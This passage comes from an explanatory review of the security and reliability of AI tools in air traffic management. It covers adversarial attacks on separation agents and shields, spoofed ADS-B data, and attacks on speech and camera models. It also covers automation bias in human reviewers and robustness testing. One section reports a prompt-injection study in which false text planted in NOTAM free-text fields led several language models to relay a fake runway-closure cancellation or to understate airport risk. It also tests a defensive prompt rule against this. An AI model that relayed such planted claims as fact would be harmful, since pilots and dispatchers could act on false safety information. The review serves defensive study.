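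This difference also matters under attack, because a plan that takes two aircraft past each other at 5.1 nautical miles fails if one reported position is slightly wrong. Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically stay separated even when a reported horizontal position is badly wrong, as long as their altitude data are correct. An agent that can only turn aircraft and change their speed can't use vertical separation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes to assess a newer Bluebird agent with the same course, including how well it keeps aircraft apart when pilots carry out instructions imprecisely.

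Researchers have also tested language models as controllers. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's side of a real conversation from a light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay and had them supply the controller's replies. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for the use of call signs and 2.1 for whether the instruction was operationally correct. A human expert who regraded 180 replies gave scores about a point higher but also scored correctness lowest. Ghazanfari and colleagues advise keeping such models out of the control loop for now.

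The low scores partly reflect the set-up, since the models had no radar picture or live weather and often could not have known the right instruction. Stronger models have also come out since. The way errors built up is a more lasting concern. Under the most restrictive prompt, models began to answer with just "Roger", and each such reply in the record made the next one more likely. Replacing the models' replies in the record with the real controller's words mostly fixed the problem. A false entry in the record might therefore affect many later instructions, but Ghazanfari and colleagues didn't test an attack.

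Extra training helps language models separate aircraft when they have the traffic data. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tested models that keep small drones apart in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator. Without extra training, the model had many near mid-air collisions and rarely completed its task. Training it on decisions labelled by people gave the most reliable results.

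### How much would carry over to real airspace?

The attacker in the SafeDQN experiments has far more access than a real one is likely to get. It knows the network's weights and can change all 20 inputs, including the agent's own speed and the location of its target. Someone sending false ADS-B messages could alter at most the 12 numbers that describe the neighbouring aircraft. Spoofing satellite navigation could change the agent's own position, but it would also affect other aircraft nearby.

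Wang and colleagues also let each input change independently at every step. This could produce a jittery track, which tracking software might smooth out or reject. The drone experiments are more realistic in this respect because their spoofing shifts the position by a constant or gradually changing amount.

The simulated traffic is much simpler than real traffic. In the SafeDQN simulation, the other aircraft never react, and there are no pilots to question an instruction. Carvell and colleagues blame this kind of simplification for the slow progress of automation over more than 50 years of research. The simplification could make the attacks look more or less dangerous than they are. Real pilots and controllers might prevent some of the collisions, but a wrong turn in a busy sector could also create new conflicts with other manoeuvring aircraft.

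The experiments also leave out TCAS, the last layer of protection. It would resolve some of the simulated encounters between airliners, so the collision rates don't predict real accidents. The omission matters less for small drones, which generally don't carry TCAS. Separation also has to be safe enough without TCAS, so an agent that often loses separation would be unacceptable even with TCAS as a backup.

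### Can a conventional rule overrule the agent?

Shielding is a defence in which a conventional program checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would lead to a conflict with a safer one. Engineers can analyse the program's rule without understanding the neural network, which makes shielding attractive for safety assurance.

For two aircraft at the same level, a simple shield calculates how close they will come within a look-ahead time *T*:

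$$m=\min_{0\le t\le T}\lVert d+vt\rVert$$

Here *d* is the other aircraft's position relative to the agent's aircraft and *v* is its relative velocity. The shield blocks the action if *m* is below five nautical miles. Suppose two aircraft are flying in opposite directions at 480 knots each, on parallel tracks three miles apart, and the other aircraft is 40 miles ahead. They will pass in two and a half minutes with *m* equal to three, so the shield should block the action. If false data place the other aircraft three miles farther to the side, *m* becomes six and the shield allows the action. The agent and the shield fail together because both use the same false position.

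SafeDQN shows the same weakness in practice. Its safety network works like a learned shield that can veto actions, but it also receives the altered observation. Attacks on that network caused collisions despite the veto.

Engineers can add a margin for bad data. If positions may be wrong by up to *E* and velocities by up to *E*<sub>v</sub>, the shield should require

$$m\ge 5+E+E_vT$$

With a position error of three miles, a velocity error of 12 knots and a look-ahead of five minutes, the required separation rises from five miles to nine. A circle of that radius covers more than three times the area, so the sector would hold far fewer aircraft. An attacker who can cause a larger error than the designers assumed could still get past the shield.

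Tests with random errors may make a shield look safer than it is. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to test conventional rules in BlueSky by adding noise to positions and velocities. Updates are sent once a second and 80% arrive, so if losses are independent, the chance of missing any given three in a row is 0.8%. Random position errors also tend to average out over successive updates, but a steady false offset does not.

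An attacker could also use a ghost aircraft to make the shield block a safe action and order an unnecessary turn, much as the false alerts near Washington led crews to break off their landings. If ghost aircraft made every action look unsafe, the shield would need a fallback, such as handing the decision to a controller.

A shield is more useful when it has its own source of data. If the agent relies on ADS-B and the shield uses radar or multilateration, an attacker has to falsify both sources. A second source may not exist over oceans, where radar is scarce, or for small drones that all navigate by GPS. Without one, a shield would add little protection against false positions.

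## Can speech, camera and language models be misled?

Speech, camera and language models work on sound, images and text rather than on positions and speeds. All of them make many mistakes even without an attacker. The evidence on deliberate attacks is strongest for language models, which researchers have tested by adding false text to real aviation notices. For speech and camera models, the evidence comes almost entirely from other fields.

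### From a radio call to a command

Speech recognition software can go wrong when it transcribes a radio call, or when it then labels the callsign, the command ("descend") and the value ("flight level one hundred"). Researchers usually measure the quality of the transcript by its word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words and *N* the number of words spoken.

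Real radio audio is much harder to transcribe than clean speech. Chung trained versions of a language model that takes audio directly as input (*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, 2026). The word error rate was 1.18% on simulated controller speech and 16.70% on real recordings of Czech-accented English. Noise, fast speech and accents probably all contribute to the difference, but these figures don't separate their effects.

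A recognizer also needs examples from the place where it will work. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (Park and Yang, 2026), Whisper Large-v3, a general-purpose speech model, had a word error rate of 66.84% on 145 transmissions from the tower at Daytona Beach, Florida. Training on 673 local transmissions reduced this to 26.09%, and adding 288 artificial ones reduced it to 21.88%. Some of the last improvement may have been luck, because the artificial speech lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point on average over five repeated training runs.

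Training a speech recognizer on the accents of the pilots it will transcribe helps too. Chung cites a model adapted to Southeast Asian accents that had a word error rate of 9.82%, lower than that of versions trained on Western accents. A recognizer will therefore probably mishear some pilots more often than others.

The word error rate is only a rough guide to safety, because it counts a lost "good morning" the same as a wrong digit in a callsign. At Daytona Beach, the artificial speech lowered the word error rate, but the number of transcripts with a complete callsign fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. Conversely, *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that software at an airport without a tower accurately identified the speaking aircraft and its intention despite many transcription errors.

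### Checking a readback or entering a command

Pilots repeat important instructions in what is called a readback, and the controller listens for mistakes. Software can make the same check by comparing the labels from the two transmissions. In Chung's test of labelling, the model got every label right in only 21 of 56 samples. Its F1 score was 0.955 for callsigns, 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent test data, including a label that created a runway 143, which can't exist. In one comparison that Chung cites, people were 95.6% accurate at spotting readback errors and an earlier automated system was 59.9% accurate. Another earlier system detected more than 80% of errors.

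A readback check needs correct transcripts of both the controller and the pilot. If the software gets the value right 95% of the time in each, and the errors are independent, about one correct readback in ten will look wrong. The check is less likely to miss a real mistake, because the software would have to transcribe the pilot's wrong number as the controller's right one. It is possible, though not a measured result, that a model that uses context to resolve unclear sounds would do this more often, because the number it has just transcribed from the controller is the one the pilot is most likely to say.

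Using speech recognition to enter commands is riskier than using it to check readbacks. If a readback checker misses an error, the controller can still hear it, as now. With command entry, there is only one transcript, and other software relies on it. If the recognizer records flight level 330 when the controller said 230, a conflict detection tool that uses the record will check the wrong altitude. The controller therefore needs to confirm each entry, at least for altitudes and headings.

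The plans closest to service avoid both roles. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs more than 100 facilities in the US and abroad, announced in December that it will use an AI model from the aircraft maker Archer Aviation to search radio transcripts. Ryan (2026) lists the intended uses as incident investigations, quality reviews and controller training in *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*, but gives no start date. Anyone who doubts a transcript during an investigation can replay the recording. Archer is also working on a transcription feature that should help private pilots spot readback errors.

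### Adversarial audio on a noisy channel

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, made a speech classifier give an answer of their choice in 87% of attempts by adding slight noise, without knowing the model's design. The noise rarely changed what human listeners heard. But they altered the digital audio file directly, and sound that travels through the air changes on the way. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, describe this change with a filter *h*. With background noise *n* added, the recognizer receives

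$$r = h * (x+\delta) + n$$

where *x* is the speech, *δ* is the attacker's added sound and the star means that the filter blends each moment with echoes of earlier ones. The attack must work on *r*, although the attacker controls only *δ*.

Schönherr and colleagues studied rooms, but on an aircraft radio *h* would also include the microphone, transmitter and receiver, which together pass only a narrow band of frequencies. Changes as faint as those of Alzantot and colleagues would probably disappear in the static, so an attacker would need louder ones. The static would also partly hide these louder changes, since listeners expect some hiss on the frequency. An attacker with access to the stored or transmitted digital audio would bypass the radio channel.

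No attack on a speech recognizer for air traffic radio seems to have been published. As with ADS-B, someone with a transmitter has simpler options, such as speaking a false instruction or talking over a real one. According to Park and Yang, US investigators found that blocked transmissions kept critical instructions from being fully received before the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport.

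### What a digital tower's software sees

The first two digital towers in the United States are now in service at Bartow, Florida, and Kenai, Alaska. AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026) lists five more planned sites. Norway's largest remote centre manages more than a dozen airfields. One purpose of digital towers is to serve airports where a conventional tower would cost too much.

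Recognition software adds labels to the camera picture. A detector draws a box around each object it recognizes, such as an aircraft or a fuel truck, and scores how certain the match is. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software can follow each object's path and keep a label on it. The survey *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) describes a camera system that records aircraft movements at airports without towers.

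Fog is an obvious problem. In the usual model, an object's contrast falls exponentially with its distance *d*:

$$C = C_0\,e^{-3d/V}$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the contrast at close range and *V* is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 1,500 metres, a vehicle 750 metres away has already lost 78% of its contrast. At night, a detector trained mostly on daylight pictures faces a distribution shift, and an infrared camera helps only if the training data included infrared images.

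Published error rates for tower cameras in fog or darkness are hard to find. The closest evidence is from drone detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines the trade-off between training for fog and performance in clear skies. Its results may not apply to tower cameras, because a drone detector looks for small objects in the air, while a tower's software must also find vehicles against grass and concrete.

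Attacks on camera models come mainly from research on surveillance and self-driving cars. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) that a printed patch could hide the person holding it from a detector. Distance makes such attacks harder, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues found in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a network still recognized most pictures of altered stop signs taken from varying distances and angles. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers to work across such changes, which made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

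A tower camera is much farther from its targets than a car is from a stop sign. If the camera spreads 3,840 pixels across 60 degrees, a one-metre patch is about 37 pixels wide at 100 metres but fewer than four at a kilometre, which leaves little room for a pattern. Motion also helps the defender, because the tracker needs only an occasional detection to keep an object's path. An attack that worked independently in 85% of frames would hide an object for 25 frames in a row less than 2% of the time. The real chance would be higher because successive frames look alike.

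Even a successful patch would hide the aircraft only from the software. The controller could still see it on the screen, unless they had come to rely on the software to flag aircraft and stopped checking. An attacker with access to the video link could replace or freeze the picture, which would mislead both the controller and the software.

### Language models that invent facts

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce fluent statements that have no factual basis, which researchers often call hallucination. The uses developers propose in aviation mostly involve reading. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn NOTAMs, the short notices that tell pilots about closed runways or broken equipment, into structured data. It was 30.4 percentage points more accurate than the model they started from. Ghazanfari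 and colleagues describe another model, CHATATC, which was trained on more than 80,000 records of past ground delays and answers planning questions that aren't critical to safety.

Language models still have gaps in their knowledge of aviation procedures. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) gave 44 models 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation rules and ground operations. The best model in June got 82.7% right, compared with about 95% for professionals in an informal conference quiz. US regulations were the hardest category, although a few answers were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

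Language models can invent an assessment when they lack the information to make one. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), Brooker asked models to assess an airport. Nearly all the prompts in one group supplied notices only for other airports, so the right answer was that there was no information. Two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, called the airport normal in about nine out of ten cases, with or without an attack. Four commercial models did so in at most 2% of cases.

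Stricter instructions don't always stop a language model from making things up. Ghazanfari and colleagues were testing generated controller replies when a pilot found false details in them. They then added a list of permitted radio frequencies and examples of past mistakes to the prompt, but the lightest prompts still gave the best results overall.

### Instructions hidden in a NOTAM

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions or false claims in text that a language model will read. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and doesn't reliably distinguish them. The attacker only has to get a sentence to the model and doesn't need to compute a gradient or keep a perturbation *δ* small.

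NOTAMs are a natural target. Each has a coded line, the Q line, that gives the subject and its condition, such as a closed runway. A free-text field, Item E, describes the same thing in abbreviated English. Existing checks cover the format and the sender but not the meaning of Item E. Brooker assumes an attacker who can add text to Item E, for example through a stolen account, but doesn't change the Q line.

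Three of four commercial models rejected or flagged planted text in 87 to 97% of outputs when it contained giveaways such as invented exemption codes. Brooker then added text in the style of a real NOTAM to genuine FAA notices, and all seven models he tested passed some of it on as fact. In one case, a notice closed a runway at Atlanta and the planted text claimed that airport staff had cancelled the closure. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the airport green, the safest of three levels, even though its answer included a remark that a cancellation normally needs a separate notice.

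The main defence was a rule in the prompt that Item E can't override its own Q line and that the model must report contradictions instead of repeating them. The table shows results for 40 attacks that Brooker wrote after fixing the rule. "Understated" means the rating was less serious than the code required, and "relayed" means the planted claim reached the user as fact. The last column counts harmless notices that the model flagged.

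| Model | No rule: understated / relayed | With rule: understated / relayed | With rule: flags on 60 clean notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| qwen3.8-27b (open-weight) | 12 / 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 14 / 16 | 7 / 4 | 5 of 59 |

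The rule protected Claude Haiku 5.5 as well as it protected Opus, but Haiku flagged more than half of the clean notices, so a dispatcher would soon stop reading its warnings.

A conventional program can close the remaining gap in the ratings. It decodes the Q line into a minimum severity and takes whichever rating is more serious:

$$v=\max(v_{\text{model}},\,v_{\text{code}})$$

This works like a shield with its own source of data, because the program never reads Item E. The model can still repeat the false claim beside a correct rating. The method also fails if the attacker forges a complete cancellation, including its code, because the notice would then contain no contradiction.

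Brooker also tried a program that searched Item E for suspicious phrases and added its findings to the model's prompt. When the program missed an attack, it reported no conflict, and six of the seven models then flagged fewer of these attacks than with the rule alone. For qwen3.8-27b, the count fell from 23 to 11 out of 40. Such a filter is safer if it adds nothing to the prompt when it finds nothing.

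In an earlier part of the study, two professional pilots reviewed the same outputs without knowing which ones contained attacks. Of the 48 outputs that relayed a fake claim of authority, one pilot judged 98% compromised. The other judged only 14% compromised, mostly because the risk rating beside the claim was still correct. The stricter view seems better for a briefing tool, since a crew might act on a nonexistent exemption regardless of the rating.

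Brooker ran each test once and used only 24 NOTAM-style texts. Brooker also wrote both the attacks and the defences, so an attacker who adapted to the rule might do better. To judge whether the claims were relayed, Brooker used other language models, not people. The tests also concern information for crews and dispatchers more than air traffic control. Brooker describes, but has not tested, an attack on traffic flow management in which false text in a flight plan's remarks leads an AI tool to give the flight priority.

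### Language models and separation

No authority appears to let a language model influence aircraft separation. In September, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would give controllers information but would not make operational decisions on its own (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He also distinguished the tools under consideration from the most advanced general-purpose models. Some lawmakers fear that SMART could hallucinate, though the FAA hasn't said that it contains a language model. In Europe, EASA is still extending its machine learning guidance to other AI techniques.

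Chung's speech recognizer is built on a language model. If such a system entered altitudes into the records that a conflict detector reads, it would affect the separation between aircraft without giving an instruction. An approval that covers only the model's advice would not cover this effect.

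## Would the people reviewing the output notice an error?

The usual answer to worries about wrong or manipulated output is that a person checks it. The FAA leaves controllers responsible for separation whatever SMART recommends, and most of the tools still in research leave the final decision to a controller or pilot. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) called keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for software that fails in situations its designers did not foresee.

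In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" "is not enough". Human review can also reduce the evidence a developer has to produce. According to the same paper, an aviation organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool, meaning formally show that it is fit for its purpose, if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. A reviewer who sees only what the tool shows can hardly verify that output independently.

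### Hours to check a plan, seconds to check a turn

A traffic manager who reviews a reroute in the morning has time to call an airline or compare weather forecasts. But the manager can't look up the right answer, because the traffic at four in the afternoon hasn't happened yet. A forecast of 34 flights looks as reasonable as one of 38. If the forecast turns out wrong, the weather may be the cause, so managers get little feedback on which recommendations to distrust.

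A controller can check a tool's advice against the present positions of the aircraft, but has little time to do so. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, get 16 nautical miles closer every minute. In the time available, the controller has to notice the error, work out another instruction, transmit it and wait for a pilot to act.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a controller may see two aircraft tracks converging but still trust a conflict detector that has not marked them. Complacency is checking the machine less than the task requires, such as never looking at the pair because the detector has not marked it.

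*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, cites studies that found complacency in both experts and novices. Complacency is more likely when the tool is highly reliable. In one cited experiment, people detected more failures when the tool was less reliable, but still did worse than people working without it.

Two probabilities determine how many errors get past the reviewer:

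$$P(\text{unnoticed error}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{error})$$

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its wary users miss 20% of the errors. Then 1% of its outputs are wrong and unnoticed. A much more accurate tool might be wrong in 0.1% of cases, while its trusting users miss 80% of the errors, which leaves 0.08% wrong and unnoticed. The second tool is clearly safer in ordinary use. But an attacker who can cause an error at will only has to get past the reviewer, and would succeed 80% of the time with the second tool, compared with 20% with the first.

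### When conflict tools fail

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues at the University of Western Australia, tested how quickly people step in when a tool misses a conflict. In the experiment, 204 students managed a simulated sector that usually held about eight aircraft. Over three half-hour sessions, 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to lose separation. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided what to do. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and gave no sign of the other six.

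Students with the automatic resolver took 12.1 seconds longer to step in than students without it. In that time, two airliners approaching head-on would close 3.2 nautical miles, more than half of the usual separation minimum. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the six conflicts they caught.

The students caught fewer errors when they were busier. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching a conflict the software had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally caught 80% would catch about 70% at one point above average and 57% at two. Tiredness had a similar but smaller effect. Students caught more of the software's failures when they trusted it more than usual, perhaps because they had learned when to expect them. An earlier experiment by the same group found that growing trust slowed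 people down, so the effect of trust is unsettled.

The students were not controllers, who would probably be better at spotting converging tracks. On the other hand, a tool that misses one in five conflicts keeps its users alert. No authority would put a tool that bad into service, so real users would have far fewer failures to learn from.

Another simulation published in 2025, with 192 participants, came closer to that situation because the automation failed only once. Some participants had highlighting, some had an automatic resolver and some had both. The table compares the other groups with the resolver-only group.

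| Tools provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with resolver only |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | (baseline) |
| Both | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower, and detection 23.6 seconds faster |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

A second aid helped people notice when the first failed, as long as the second still worked. When both failed together, people did worse than if they had never had the second aid, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to guide where they looked. Griffiths and colleagues found no such difference in the number of conflicts missed, possibly because their students had learned from six failures to examine unmarked pairs too.

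Evidence from working controllers is scarcer. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers in France during a 24-minute simulation of heavy traffic. In the last eight minutes, the software marked some unresolved conflicts as handled, much as a manipulated tool might. But the researchers based their performance score on an expert's ratings, the controllers' own ratings and how fast the controllers answered a pop-up question, so the score doesn't show what share of conflicts they missed.

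### Reviewing a reroute under time pressure

The experiment closest to the work of a SMART reviewer is *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017). Sixteen volunteers at an FAA research centre, none with experience in traffic flow management, had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. Each flight had six possible routes, which the researchers scored for weather, congestion and delay. Software recommended either one or three of them. In the scenarios with poor advice, the best route was never among the recommendations.

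Participants could look up the other routes, but had to wait three seconds for each. With one recommendation per flight, checking all the alternatives meant spending 75 of the 240 seconds just waiting. Meanwhile, they had to answer messages and report overloaded sectors.

Participants found good routes despite poor advice from the software when they had few messages and reports to handle. When they had many, poor advice led to the lowest scores in the experiment. Half of the participants had learned beforehand when the software was reliable. They said they relied on it more when its advice was good, while the others relied on it about equally whether its advice was good or poor. This training raised scores only in the busy scenarios.

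The effects were small, with average scores all between 3,950 and 4,300 points. None of the advice was dangerous, because even the poor recommendations were the second- to fifth-best of six safe routes. The pattern still matters for SMART, because planners most need rerouting advice on stormy days, when they have the least time to question it.

Professionals can be influenced too. Smith and colleagues had 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots plan flights with three versions of a planning tool. Computer suggestions that came early in the participants' own evaluation affected how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. A traffic manager who receives a finished recommendation is in the same position, and may look mainly for reasons to accept it.

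### Why a deliberate error may be harder to notice

Some random errors are absurd, such as a route through the middle of a storm, but an attacker can discard those and choose more plausible ones. European researchers who tested advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft found that controllers responded more positively when it kept aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. Controllers would therefore probably scrutinize wrong advice less if it followed their habits than if it looked strange.

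An attacker can also choose when to attack. Griffiths et al. and Woroch et al. both found that people corrected fewer of the software's mistakes when they were busy. Storm forecasts and holiday schedules are public, so an outsider can guess when that will be.

Reviewers face a more basic difficulty when their display uses the same false data as the tool. If a false ADS-B position reaches both the conflict detector and the controller's screen, a controller who checks carefully will confirm the detector's answer. The controller has reasoned correctly from false information, so this isn't automation bias, and greater vigilance would not help.

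Shared data also weaken SMART's chain of four reviewers, which runs from the FAA specialists to the airline. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of errors, one error in 10,000 gets past all four, but that rises to one in ten if they all rely on the same data and miss the same errors.

These arguments are mostly inference. There seems to be no published experiment in which controllers or traffic managers reviewed advice that an attacker had manipulated. Brooker's test with NOTAM briefings comes closest, but its two reviewers, both pilots, disagreed widely.

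### Do experts reject bad advice?

Reviewers turn down some advice. They rejected eight of the 58 SMART recommendations that Delta counted around Atlanta, but nobody has published whether those eight were the bad ones. The expert who reviewed VizADS-B's alarms quickly recognized the false ones, but was not directing traffic at the time. The novices in Woroch and colleagues' study could also overcome poor advice when they had time. There is no measurement of how often experienced staff reject advice that is wrong.

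There is better evidence that imperfect tools can still be useful. Woroch and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which advice that resolved only 80% of conflicts led to better performance than no advice. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, heavier traffic significantly reduced conflict detection only when they worked without automated support. Removing the tool would therefore prevent the errors it causes, but could lead controllers to miss more conflicts in heavy traffic.

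### What would make the review effective?

Reviewers need independent information most when there is an attacker, because it is their only protection if the tool and the display share false data. A controller could check radar, and a traffic manager could check a count of filed flight plans that SMART has not processed. Asking the manager for a rough judgement before showing the recommendation would also reduce the influence that Smith and colleagues observed.

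Reviewers also need enough time and real power to refuse. SMART's local managers can decline a reroute, but that power is weaker if they must justify every refusal but not their acceptances. EASA lists override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, along with training, alerting and clear responsibility. Recovery matters because a controller who rejects an automatic instruction at the last moment needs a safe alternative, which is hard to find in a sector the tool has already filled with traffic.

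Training helps most if it covers the situations in which the tool fails, as it did for half of the participants in Woroch and colleagues' study. US lawmakers asked the FAA in October how it trains staff to use SMART, and Ryan reports that the announcement of the national expansion did not include an answer. The FAA has sponsored *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which advises the people who design and buy such tools. It covers software that raises alerts, helps diagnose faults or recommends plans.

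Showing reviewers how certain the tool is can help, depending on the format. Woroch and colleagues cite research in which people made better use of alerts labelled "possible", "likely" or "urgent". People can misuse an exact percentage. In another experiment they cite, some people who knew that a tool was about 80% reliable agreed with it about 80% of the time. If the tool gives yes-or-no answers and people pick at random which ones to reject, they will be right in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. They would be right in 80% of cases if they always agreed, but they would then accept every error an attacker caused. A label also doesn't help when an attack leaves the tool confident in its wrong answer.

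Finally, people need practice without the tool, or they may lose the skill they need to review its output. Simulator sessions can provide that practice and also measure how well people review. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. One way to find out would be to plant known errors in a simulation, including plausible ones at the busiest moments, and count how many the staff catch. The FAA's published results for SMART include no such count.

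## Can a model's robustness be tested or proved?

Reviewers may miss a model's errors, so its developers need evidence before it enters service that such errors are rare. For conventional software, much of that evidence comes from tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Engineers do this under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-278A, its counterpart for ground systems. They also measure how much of the code their tests run, which helps them find code that does something no requirement calls for.

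Neither tracing code to requirements nor measuring test coverage works well on a neural network. The code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, while the network's behaviour comes from weights learned from data. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) points out that nobody can map the parameters in a network's inner layers to requirements. Test coverage is weak evidence because a single input may run every line of the code. If a network has 300 nodes that can each be on or off, there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, a 91-digit number, and that input tests only one of them.

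### How many hours without a failure would be enough?

Developers could instead treat the model as a sealed box and count its failures. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

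A common aviation target for hazardous failures is no more than one per 10 million hours. Showing that a model meets it takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years of continuous operation. Running the model in all 22 US en route centres at once would shorten this to about 156 years, but only if the centres' errors were independent. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Retraining produces a new model, so the count starts again.

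Simulation is faster, but its results depend on the simulator's accuracy. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mentions that earlier work tested ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, we could be 95% confident only that the system would fail in at most one in 500,000 encounters like those simulated.

The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the linear sector model, an attacker could cause a false warning by changing all 200 inputs by 0.1 in the right directions. Suppose all the weights are the same size, and a tester instead changes each input by 0.1 in a random direction. The warning appears only if more than 160 of the 200 changes push the score upward. The chance of that is less than one in a billion billion. At a million trials a second,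 the tester would expect to wait tens of thousands of years for a failure that an attacker who knows the weights can cause on the first attempt.

### Testing by attacking

Testers can search for harmful inputs in the same way as an attacker. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\right)$$

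Each round moves every input by a small amount *α* in the direction that increases the loss *L*. The operation Π<sub>ε</sub> then pulls back any input that has moved more than *ε* from its original value. Testers restart from different random points because a search can get stuck.

A search that finds a failure is conclusive, since anyone can run the model on the same input and see it fail, but when a search finds nothing, a different one might still succeed. The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how much a simple search can miss. For each query in this annual contest, a program must either prove that a network satisfies a property over a range of inputs or find an input that violates it. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for violations with projected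 gradient descent, found 38 of the 47 violations in the ACAS Xu queries. In another set, whose designers had hidden violations from this kind of search, it found none, while the winning program found 45.

Test results also depend on how much access the tester has to the network. In a set of queries about sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found all 662 violations, while a program that could only submit inputs and observe outputs found 203. Developers who test a supplier's model without seeing its weights may therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

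Attack-based testing takes little enough computation to repeat after every update. But it is useful in air traffic management only if the search stays within the set *F* of plausible tracks. Otherwise, developers may spend their time fixing failures that no attacker could cause.

### Adversarial training

Developers can improve the model by training it on the inputs that such a search finds. In adversarial training, the program attacks each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues described this as minimizing the maximum loss that an attack can cause. With ten attack steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

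It gives no guarantee, because the program only approximates the worst attack and may not prepare the model for a different kind of attack, as the drone experiments showed.

Making a network's robustness provable also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained using both attacks and calculated worst-case bounds. Their "certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program proved that no change to the image within a set limit alters the answer. With a limit of 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same design with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

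A traffic forecast would probably involve a similar trade-off. A sector model that learns to ignore one extra aircraft from each direction will resist an attack that adds fake aircraft in this way, but it will also ignore real ones, which may be enough to fill the sector.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including inputs from attacks that nobody has invented yet. For the linear sector model, the proof is short. If no input changes by more than 0.05, the score can rise by at most 0.05 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.5, so an hour that scored −0.6 stays below zero.

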